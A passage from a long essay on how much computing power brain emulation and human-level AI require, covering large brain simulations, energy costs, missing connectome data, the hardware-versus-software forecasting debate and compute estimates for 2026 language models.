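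Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that if supercomputers kept improving as they had up to 2008, a billion dollars would buy enough arithmetic for level 5 by about 2022. El Capitan cost about $600 million and is thousands of times too slow for level 5. Their more cautious forecast, based on the prices of ordinary computers, put the date around 2049.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have run several models with about as many neurons as a human brain or a large part of it. All but one of those in this table are at about level 4 or simpler.

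| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| Random network on the K computer | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Human cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 |
| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (level 5) | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 |
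| Random network on Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | – |
| The same network on JUPITER, projected | 20 billion | 100 trillion | – |

IBM's 2012 simulation had about six times as many neurons as a human brain. But the neurons were those of a chip IBM was designing, and their synapses were either on or off. The connections between regions only loosely followed a map of the macaque brain. IBM ran the network to test the chip's design and gave it no task to perform. IBM's researchers said they had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

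In 2013, a Japanese and German team used all 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate a network with about two per cent as many neurons as the brain. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team connected the neurons at random, so the network had no regions, senses or memories, though its synapses could change. The team wanted to show that NEST, a widely used simulation program, could use the full capacity of a machine that size. Each synapse needed up to 24 bytes of memory, three times the roadmap's allowance.

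A later model on the same computer did reproduce a piece of behaviour. It simulated the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's cells fired at realistic rates during a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The builders took the density of each cell type from anatomical studies and used statistical rules to connect the cells, so the model resembled a generic human cerebellum rather than a particular person's.

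The simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai is the closest to a whole human brain in size. The team divided the brain into blocks three millimetres across and used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each block has and how strongly the blocks connect. They then adjusted the model until it matched scans of a person looking at pictures. These scans measure blood flow, which changes over seconds, while neurons fire in milliseconds. The correlation between the model and the scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the whole cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of how people rated the emotional content of pictures correlated at 0.66 with the real ratings.

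The model has roughly half as many synapses as the lowest estimate for the brain. It also stores no information about individual synapses, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The reason may be a lack of space, since the cluster's 14,012 graphics processors, with 16 gigabytes each, together provided less than five bytes per synapse. If memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, a model like this cannot store a particular person's memories.

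The 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex has almost ten thousand times fewer neurons but far more detail. It divides each neuron into many compartments and calculates the currents in them. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied data on cell types and on the connections between regions, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which can do more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, ran the model. The model had no learning, no chemical signals that spread outside the synapses and no realistic input from the senses. At the same efficiency, simulating the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex in real time would need a machine with a capacity of about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. This is close to the roadmap's figure for level 5, though much of that capacity would be idle while the machine waited for data.

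JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, is the next candidate for a simulation at human scale. Golosio and colleagues projected that it could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, with a separate record for each synapse. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To find out whether larger networks would fit, they had four processors build their share of an imaginary larger network and measured the memory this took, without simulating any activity. The number of synapses largely determined the memory needed. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the Jülich team had shown that a network matching the human cortex could run on JUPITER, but the published work only projects that such a network would fit in memory.

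There is thus no measured slowdown factor for the human-scale network. In a smaller test, the same software simulated the visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older graphics processors. Matching a cortex in size is also far from reproducing one. The test network on Leonardo consists of two populations of neurons with random connections. A researcher at the University of Sussex said of the project that "we can't actually build brains", according to Futurism.

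### Living a thousand times slower

At a slowdown factor of 1,000, one second of brain activity takes 17 minutes, an hour takes six weeks and a day takes 2.7 years. The emulated person would not necessarily notice, because the simulated body and surroundings that Sandberg and Bostrom propose would slow down by the same factor. They estimate that, at full speed, the body would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and convincing surroundings several times that, so a few AI chips would be enough for both.

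Such an emulation could be extremely valuable to neuroscience. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) lists the origins of neurological disease and the formation of thought among its possible uses in research. Many interesting events in the brain are short. A one-minute epileptic seizure would take 17 hours to simulate, and researchers could repeat the simulation many times, changing one type of cell each time. Even much slower simulations have been useful. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley tested their equations in 1952, computing a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours, roughly ten million times longer than the spike itself. The result helped explain how nerves work.

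Conversation would be almost impossible. If the emulated person took five seconds to answer a question, the questioner would wait 83 minutes, and a one-hour interview would take six weeks. The emulation would also be hard to test, which is probably the most serious problem with running it so slowly. Watching it sleep for a night would take eleven months. Testing whether it still remembered a list of words the next day would take 2.7 years, and a mistake in the learning rule that only showed up after a month of emulated time would stay hidden for 83 years.

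Such an emulation would do little useful work either. A problem that takes a person a month would take it 83 years. Running a thousand copies would help with a thousand separate problems, but it would not speed up one long chain of reasoning. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could provide trusted human thinking while people are developing advanced AI. At this speed, an emulated adviser would take eleven months to do eight hours of work.

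A slowdown factor of 65, the best for the Fudan model, would be much more manageable. An emulated day would take about two months, and a month-long problem would take about five and a half years.

Running an emulation more slowly makes communication easier. At level 5, the program takes 10,000 steps for each second of brain activity. To run in real time, it would have to finish each step in 100 microseconds, including any exchange of messages across the building. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, it has a tenth of a second for each step. Communication delays therefore matter most when an emulation is meant to run close to real time, and beyond a certain point adding more chips would no longer make it faster.

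### Whether energy rules it out

A human brain uses 12 to 20 watts, while a supercomputer uses tens of millions. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this difference rules out machines far more intelligent than people as long as computers use semiconductor chips. They start from the energy needed to simulate one brain.

One estimate of the power required uses figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model the rodent brain in great detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to cover one second of activity, using about 8 billion joules. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it in real time would take about 80 trillion watts, some 65 times the generating capacity of the United States.

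Stiefel and Coggan's own result is about forty times higher because they made mistakes in the calculation. For example, taking eight hours to simulate one second is a slowdown factor of about 30,000, but they use 300,000. The correction hardly matters for their main estimate, which also multiplies by 8 million people and by three for superiority. It makes more difference to their optimistic case, a machine three times as capable as one person that uses a thousand times less energy than the detailed simulation. They put this at 10¹³ watts, about ten times American capacity. With the arithmetic corrected, it is about a fifth of that capacity, which a country could supply but is still far too much for one mind.

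The argument depends mostly on the premise that a machine must do as much computation as a detailed model of the brain to be as intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan state this premise openly and rule out shortcuts through clever programming. Somebody who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning will reject it, and even an emulation may not need so much detail. If the Fudan team's graphics processors drew about 300 watts each, their model would need 270 million to 500 million watts to run in real time, less than 1/100,000 of the power needed for a brain at Blue Brain's level of detail.

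Another reply is that a machine should be judged by what its electricity costs the buyer, not by the brain's efficiency. A machine that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical industrial price in the United States, that costs $16 an hour, about what a low-paid worker earns there. Electricity for a machine that did the work of a well-paid expert could cost several times as much and still be worth buying.

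This reply works well for a functional match but much less well for emulation. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a functional match, about a dozen Blackwell Ultra chips could supply it, using less than $2 of electricity an hour. Running the Fudan model in real time would use more than $20,000 of electricity an hour. A level 5 emulation in the data centre would draw around a billion watts, costing about $80,000 an hour, and would take 250 hours to emulate one hour of brain activity, so each emulated hour would cost about $20 million. A government could pay for a few such hours as an experiment, but the emulation would be too expensive for anyone to employ.

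### The missing brain

All these comparisons assume that the data for an emulation are available, but nobody has them for a human brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and the images fill 1.4 petabytes. Software traced the cells automatically, but experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron correcting its mistakes, and the first release included only 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years.

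Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is at least 14,000 times the memory of the data centre. The finished emulation would be far smaller because it needs only the wiring, but somebody would have to store or process the images first.

Mapping even a mouse brain would be a huge undertaking. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Checking the traced wiring by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, but better software is quickly reducing that cost. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing methods make about a tenth as many errors of some important kinds, and that for pieces of a cubic millimetre, correction now costs about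 as much as imaging.

The properties of the cells may be harder to measure than the wiring. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom note that silent synapses, which lack the receptors to respond normally, look the same in the images as working ones. Researchers can measure how living neurons behave, but the best recordings cover only about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, too slowly to catch every spike, and a few hundred at most in people. Light scatters in brain tissue, so existing microscopes cannot follow single cells deep inside a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think that researchers will have to learn to predict how a cell behaves from its structure and chemistry, using small animals in which they can measure everything.

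Work on the fruit fly shows how much a model can reproduce from a wiring map alone. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers finished mapping one in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model in which all the neurons follow the same simple rule and a single adjustable number sets the strength of every synapse. They checked the model against 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming, and its predictions matched 91 per cent of them. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The wiring map doesn't contain the rules by which synapses change, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly can't form memories because the model lacks those rules.

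In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and the money for large scanning facilities to be the main obstacles to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues now regard the shortage of data as a more fundamental obstacle than any hardware limit. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

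## Running a program and finding it

Today's largest computers may be powerful enough for a simple brain emulation, but nobody has the data to build one. Many well-known forecasts of human-level AI assumed that a gap of this kind would soon close, because somebody would find the right program once computers as powerful as the brain became cheap. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning in three steps:

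1. Computers will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than the brain has will become inexpensive within several decades.
2. Once it is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades.
3. There will therefore probably be human-level AI before 2060.

They attributed versions of this argument to Moravec and two other writers. Their own talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*, gave a version that allowed thirty years for the second step and added a further step, an intelligence explosion by 2070. The statistician I. J. Good had described such an explosion in 1965, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could then do the same.

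The first premise has held up fairly well. Moravec expected a machine that could do 10¹⁴ calculations per second to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The gaming PC in Byrnes's example, from January 2023, nearly reaches that speed, though it cost more than $1,000. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Moravec's figure, but if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold error moves the date by only 15 years. An error in the second premise could be far more serious, because nobody knows of a similarly steady rate of progress in learning how to build minds.

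### The disputed premise

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, did not dispute the hardware forecasts. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the website Edge, he thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he doubted that software would improve along with hardware. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching, while his new laptop took all night despite being far faster.

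This was partly because he had more files, and the time many programs need grows faster than the amount of data. Disk capacity had also grown faster than read speed. Lanier thought the main problem was that software is brittle, meaning that one small mismatch between parts written at different times can stop the whole program. Larger programs have more of these mismatches, and a faster processor doesn't remove them.

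The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by about 2030, replied to Lanier in *One Half an Argument*. In 1985, he wrote, a $5,000 speech recognition program could handle 1,000 words and required the speaker to pause between them. By the time of his reply, a $50 program could handle 100,000 words and continuous speech. The comparison doesn't show how much the software had improved, since the newer program also ran on much faster computers. Kurzweil's own estimates partly support Lanier. He thought programmers' productivity doubled every six years and the processing power a dollar buys doubled every year. At those rates, over thirty years programmers would become 32 times as productive, while a dollar would buy about a billion times as much processing power.

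Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not be enough. He expected people to learn the missing methods from the brain and to have detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. He also had a good answer to the point about brittleness. Programmers don't write out all the rules of a neural network, which gets much of its complexity from examples. If learning can replace some of the programming, faster computers can make up for some of what programmers don't know.

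The philosopher David Chalmers also rejected the second premise. In *The Singularity* (2010), he wrote that the history of AI suggested that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware", and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore considered hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

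Lanier and Chalmers show that the second premise does not follow from the first, but it could still be true if faster hardware makes the software much easier to find.

### How far performance follows hardware

Moravec cited thirty years of work on computer vision as evidence of the link between hardware and performance. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The VAX on which the 1970s team tried to run Doom 3 ran at about 1 MIPS.

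| Speed in MIPS | What a vision program can do as the images arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 | Follow a complex grey patch |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Get a coarse sense of the space around it |
| 10,000 | Find solid objects among clutter |

The last row is partly an extrapolation. Existing programs took about an hour to find the objects at 10 MIPS, so a computer a thousand times faster would need under four seconds.

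Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress before 1990 to the limited computing power available to researchers. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The pioneers had used some of the largest computers of their day. Later research groups were more numerous and had less money each, so as hardware improved, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 in the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. After that, the power available to AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs became able to recognise continuous speech and steer vehicles across the country.

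One success of the 1990s was much like the slow, clever machine that the programmers on Slashdot expected. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few people would have started it without knowing whether it would succeed.

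Chess was an exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997 while much of AI stood still. This is better evidence than the table, where hardware and methods improve together and their effects are hard to separate. But chess also has exact rules and a clear way to tell whether a program has improved, so faster computers may not be the only reason chess programs did better.

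Moravec also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But in the later experiments, Stockfish came close to Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about 1/40,000 of Deep Blue's figure. This undermines Moravec's comparison, because it suggests that Deep Blue's speed is a poor guide to how much computing power championship chess requires.

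Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on descriptions of letter shapes written by hand. Above 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, generalized this in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that general methods that make use of more computation work best in the long run, by a large margin. He wrote that researchers prefer to build what they know about a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but it makes the programs more complicated and less able to benefit from faster machines, and eventually progress stalls.

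He thought search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep using more computation almost without limit. He drew examples from four fields. In chess, deep search beat methods built on human understanding of the game. In Go, people worked hard to avoid search until a combination of search and learning from self-play succeeded, twenty years after search had succeeded in chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn what to look for replaced programs designed to find edges and simple shapes.

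Sutton gives considerable support to the second premise, because on his account researchers don't need to understand the mind in detail before they can build one. They need a method that can discover the details and enough computing power to run it. But somebody still has to invent that method. Speech recognition improved, he writes, when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". His cases come from fields in which people eventually found the means, so we can't use them to estimate how long the search will take in a field where nobody has succeeded yet. He ultimately attributes the pattern to falling hardware costs. If computing power stayed constant, he writes, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to make progress.

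### What follows if software is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg thought that software was the limit, partly because machine intelligence had not kept pace with the growth in hardware since 1970. Moravec's account of the freeze explains some of this lag, but only up to 1990, twenty years before they spoke. The lag may also exist because abilities tend to grow much more slowly than computing power. Princeton CITP, a research centre on technology policy, points out that chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. A billionfold improvement in hardware may therefore not produce a comparable leap in ability.

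If AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another, as Shulman and Sandberg suspected, adding people helps little. A model by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a milder version of this idea. In the model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress because people working in parallel get in one another's way, and improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

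Shulman and Sandberg mainly wanted to know how a software limit would affect the period after the first human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, somebody will build that AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. It will occupy the whole machine, and its owners will have to wait for better hardware before they can run many copies. An intelligence explosion would then begin slowly, at the pace of hardware improvement.

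If software is the limit, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the program. Suppose they find it fifteen years after the necessary hardware becomes affordable. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the money that would once have paid for the hardware to run one copy will then pay for enough to run about a thousand. The first human-level AI would arrive amid a hardware overhang, and its owners could immediately copy it or speed it up. The Stockfish experiments in *Measuring hardware overhang* suggest that chess had such an overhang in the 1990s, though nobody could know this until the better program existed.

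Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and abruptly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual arrival. They considered the abrupt case more dangerous because, after decades of disappointment, few people would be prepared, and whoever made the breakthrough would have a strong incentive to exploit it before making it safe.

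Their premises are in some tension with this conclusion. If ten thousand people cannot find insights much faster than a thousand, ten thousand copies of an AI may not do so either. Speeding up one copy would help more, since it shortens reasoning that cannot be split among copies, but a faster copy would still have to wait for experiments to finish. A hardware overhang could therefore bring a sudden influx of artificial workers into the economy without an equally sudden acceleration in AI research.

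They suggested developing brain emulation first as one way to avoid a late and abrupt arrival, because they expected hardware to be its main limit. But they recognised that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience instead, which would create a hardware overhang for emulations as well. The shortage of brain data that Zanichelli and colleagues describe suggests that this is happening, at least for the simplest kinds of emulation.

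### Training and discovery

The choice between an early and a late arrival assumes that the first human-level AI needs about as much computing power to create as to run. This would be roughly true of a program written by hand, but it is not true of neural networks. Moravec already expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those the robots carried, then copy the results into every robot.

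Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the difference in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as human-level AI. She started by assuming that running such an AI would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This was ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

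She then had to guess how many parameters the network would have. The networks of the time used each parameter for 1 to 100 FLOP whenever they ran, and she thought 0.1 to 10 runs per second would be enough to keep up with a person. From these ranges she settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain. Her formula for training was:

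training compute = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the FLOP needed for one second of thinking at human speed, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*^α is the number of learning episodes a network of this size needs, where *K* and α are constants she estimated from theory and from experiments with smaller networks. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of thinking in each episode. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the horizon as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse.

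A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for years. Cotra called this delay the horizon length. She thought short horizons would be enough for a good deal of valuable work, including customer service and routine programming, but that long ones might be necessary for abilities that natural selection shaped over whole lifetimes. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of training compute was about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones.

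Even the lower figure is enough compute to run Cotra's model at human speed for 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. The data centre with half a million Blackwell Ultra chips could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. Counting only arithmetic, it could run about 120,000 copies of the model at human speed, but would need about 260 years to train the model once. With long horizons, training would take 2.6 billion years.

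People learn from far less experience. Another of Cotra's estimates starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which the data centre could do in a quarter of an hour. She thought training a machine would take more than that, and set her median for this approach at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Even if everyone agrees about the brain's computing power, estimates for training can range from 10²⁴ to 10³¹ FLOP depending on the learning method.

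These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe what Cotra thought the methods of 2020 would require. In his 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was too late mainly because algorithmic efficiency improved much faster than she had assumed. But the gap between training and running a model matters whatever the exact figures are. If somebody could train Cotra's short-horizon model in a hundred days, the same computers could then run more than 100 million copies of it at human speed. The hardware overhang would be huge even if people trained the model on the first machine capable of it, so human-level AI might not arrive gradually even if it arrived early.

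Cotra's formula leaves out discovery compute, and a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit progress even when researchers have plenty of ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more hardware. The strength of this objection depends on how large the experiments must be. Discovery compute could be modest if tests on small networks reliably predict what will work in large ones, but if researchers can only judge a method at full size, each failed attempt uses as much compute as a successful one.

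### Whether the brain's figure fixes a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, attacked this whole way of forecasting in 2021. He had once used it himself. Chalmers lists his 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021 among those that relied on hardware trends, and notes that he later abandoned it. Yudkowsky now argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible at the first time *t* when

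C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where *C* is the available computing power, *K* is knowledge (not the constant in Cotra's formula) and *R* is the computing power required given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot *C* on a graph. They have no comparable measure of *K*, and they know almost nothing about *R*.

The brain is evidence that its computing power is enough for its design. Somebody trying to match it may need far more computing power if they know less than that design embodies, or less if they know a better design. Nothing in particular has to happen, then, when computers reach the brain's computing power. In chess, *R* fell a long way because the knowledge that went into Stockfish made Deep Blue's enormous speed unnecessary.

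Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a judgement that takes half a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast processor can do the same jobs one after another, but many slow processors cannot always match a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. A designer who can use long chains of steps therefore has options that evolution lacked. Yudkowsky also argued that the brain uses around half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on each operation and still use very few operations.

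We can't tell from any of this when people will find the better design. That was Yudkowsky's point about dates, and it applies to optimistic and pessimistic forecasts alike. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but treated them as a steady decline in the computing power required. Yudkowsky expected people to discover a quite different method, which would make her figures irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that no such change of method had occurred by early 2026, but credits him with expecting human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

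Shulman defended hardware forecasts in reply, although in 2010 he had stressed how little the growth of hardware seemed to have achieved. He wrote that progress in AI comes from computing power, research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few, so he argued that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power. Some progress in software also came from faster hardware, which let researchers run more experiments and made new methods worth using.

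Another commenter thought this did not follow. Even if the number of researchers stays constant, their discoveries accumulate, and some matter more than any amount of hardware. A faster computer could not make the 1960s chat program ELIZA compete with GPT-3. A third participant suggested that each algorithm benefits from more computing power only within a certain range. Above that range, the benefits soon dwindle until somebody invents an algorithm that can use the extra power. New algorithms would then matter mainly because they let progress continue as hardware grows. This suggestion fits the history of neural networks, whose later improvements often made little difference in small networks. But it assumes that people will find the next algorithm soon after they need it, which is also the second premise of the hardware argument.

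The chess experiments, which also came up in this exchange, showed that the share of progress due to hardware depends on the question. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. With modern hardware instead, it could have spent less than a thousandth as much on computing, so hardware mattered more by that standard. But software mattered more in reaching the level of 2015, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to it.

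Several commenters also thought that Yudkowsky had unfairly presented Moravec's 1988 book as predicting human-level AI in about 2010. They replied that the book gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer as fast as the brain, and 2030 for a $1,000 computer. They disagreed about how firmly Moravec had predicted the AI itself. On the milder reading, serious research could begin only once hardware was cheap, and success would come some time later.

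Shulman used biology to set rough limits, so his defence doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power to fix a date. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so the total computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons gives a rough upper limit on what people should need to find it, unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky. At the other end, he thought a program with less computing power than an insect's brain was unlikely to be human-level AI. These limits are many orders of magnitude apart, and a forecaster who doesn't know where the requirement lies between them should expect the best chance of success while computing power is rising quickly through that range.

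On this view, the yearly chance of human-level AI would fall if computing power stopped growing. Yudkowsky's formula allows a better chance of success in that case, because *R* can keep falling while *C* stays constant, as long as people keep learning how to build minds.

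## What AI systems of 2026 show about the computing power needed

Yudkowsky thought that forecasters knew almost nothing about *R*, the computing power that human-level AI requires given what people know. But any program that already does a particular task sets an upper limit on *R* for that task. If a program translates a page in ten seconds on a certain computer, then translating a page that fast requires no more computing power than that computer has. This limit doesn't depend on the brain's computing power.

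### What a working program proves

A program's success at a task shows that the machine is powerful enough, but a failure doesn't show that the machine is too weak, because a better program might succeed on it. Stockfish has come close to Kasparov's chess rating at about the speed of a 1994 processor, though in 1994 no program for a home PC could play as well as he did, and it would have been reasonable to blame the PC. Better programs can therefore only add to the list of tasks that we know present machines can handle.

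A working program also sets only an upper limit on the computing power a task needs. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second when it beat Kasparov, far more than a good program needed.

Getting from single tasks to human-level AI is harder. Suppose people had a separate program for every kind of mental work on a long list. A computer that ran one program at a time would need enough memory for all of them, enough speed for the most demanding one, and some way of choosing between them. Such a collection would be very useful, but people can also learn jobs that no one had listed. A collection that can't do this is not human-level AI, however many programs it contains. A working program also doesn't show that its makers could have developed it on the computer that runs it.

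### What a language model needs to run

For each token, a language model does about two FLOP per active parameter, one to multiply a number by the parameter and one to add the result to a total. The active parameters are those the model uses for that token, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second needs:

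2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and about the speed of one PlayStation 5.

Leading companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so outsiders can only estimate it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the models in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series might have about 450 billion active parameters. A commenter under *my picture of the present in ai* suggests perhaps 800 billion for the largest models of 2026. Speed matters as much as size. A comment under *model size scaling in 2023 2031* cites a forecast that equates human speed with about 13 tokens per second. The same comment estimates from prices that Anthropic's automated researchers (AI agents that run experiments) each produced at most about a million tokens an hour, or 278 per second.

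| Case | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 100 billion | 50 | 10¹³ |
| Claude Opus 4 series, human speed | 450 billion | 13 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Claude Opus 4 series, faster | 450 billion | 50 | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Largest models of 2026 | 800 billion | 50 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Claude Opus 4 series, busy agent | 450 billion | 278 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |

All these figures are in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. They exclude the computation needed to look back over earlier text. That computation grows with the length of the text, so a model working through a long document needs more computing power.

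Using a team of agents multiplies the computing power needed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents did research for twelve weeks. If each had worked at the busy agent's rate, the team would have needed 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's highest figure for one brain. It is usually fairer to compare the team with 936 people. But if it takes the whole team to get a result that one person could get, the whole team's computing power should be compared with that of one brain.

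Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic for these models, as it was for the simplest brain emulations. Nesov assumes an Opus model uses about an eighth of its parameters at a time, which would give it 3.6 trillion parameters in total. At one byte each, they would fill thirteen Blackwell Ultra chips. Writing 50 tokens per second for one user would take about 2 per cent of one chip's capacity for low-precision arithmetic, but the memory bandwidth of nearly three chips. Companies reduce the bandwidth needed per user by serving many users at once, so the chips use each parameter many times after fetching it.

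### Training compute and a human lifetime

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 31 years. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. BackslashN notes that this figure includes both reinforcement learning and pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

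A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP therefore used about a hundred times as much computation as a brain does by the age of 31. This ratio depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the two totals would be equal, and if it runs at 10¹³, the model would have used 10,000 times as much. 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer a great deal of computation. The data centre with half a million Blackwell Ultra chips could do it in 28 hours at its peak low-precision speed.

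The difference in experience is larger. On Nesov's assumptions, an Opus model learned from about 27 trillion tokens. A person who took in 13 tokens per second, day and night, for 31 years would take in about 13 billion, some 2,000 times fewer. People also learn from what they see and do, so this count understates their experience, but it suggests that they learn much more from each sentence than the model does.

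Cotra's median estimates of 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP were far higher, but they were for transformative AI. Whether the Claude models of 2026 come close to that depends on what they can do.

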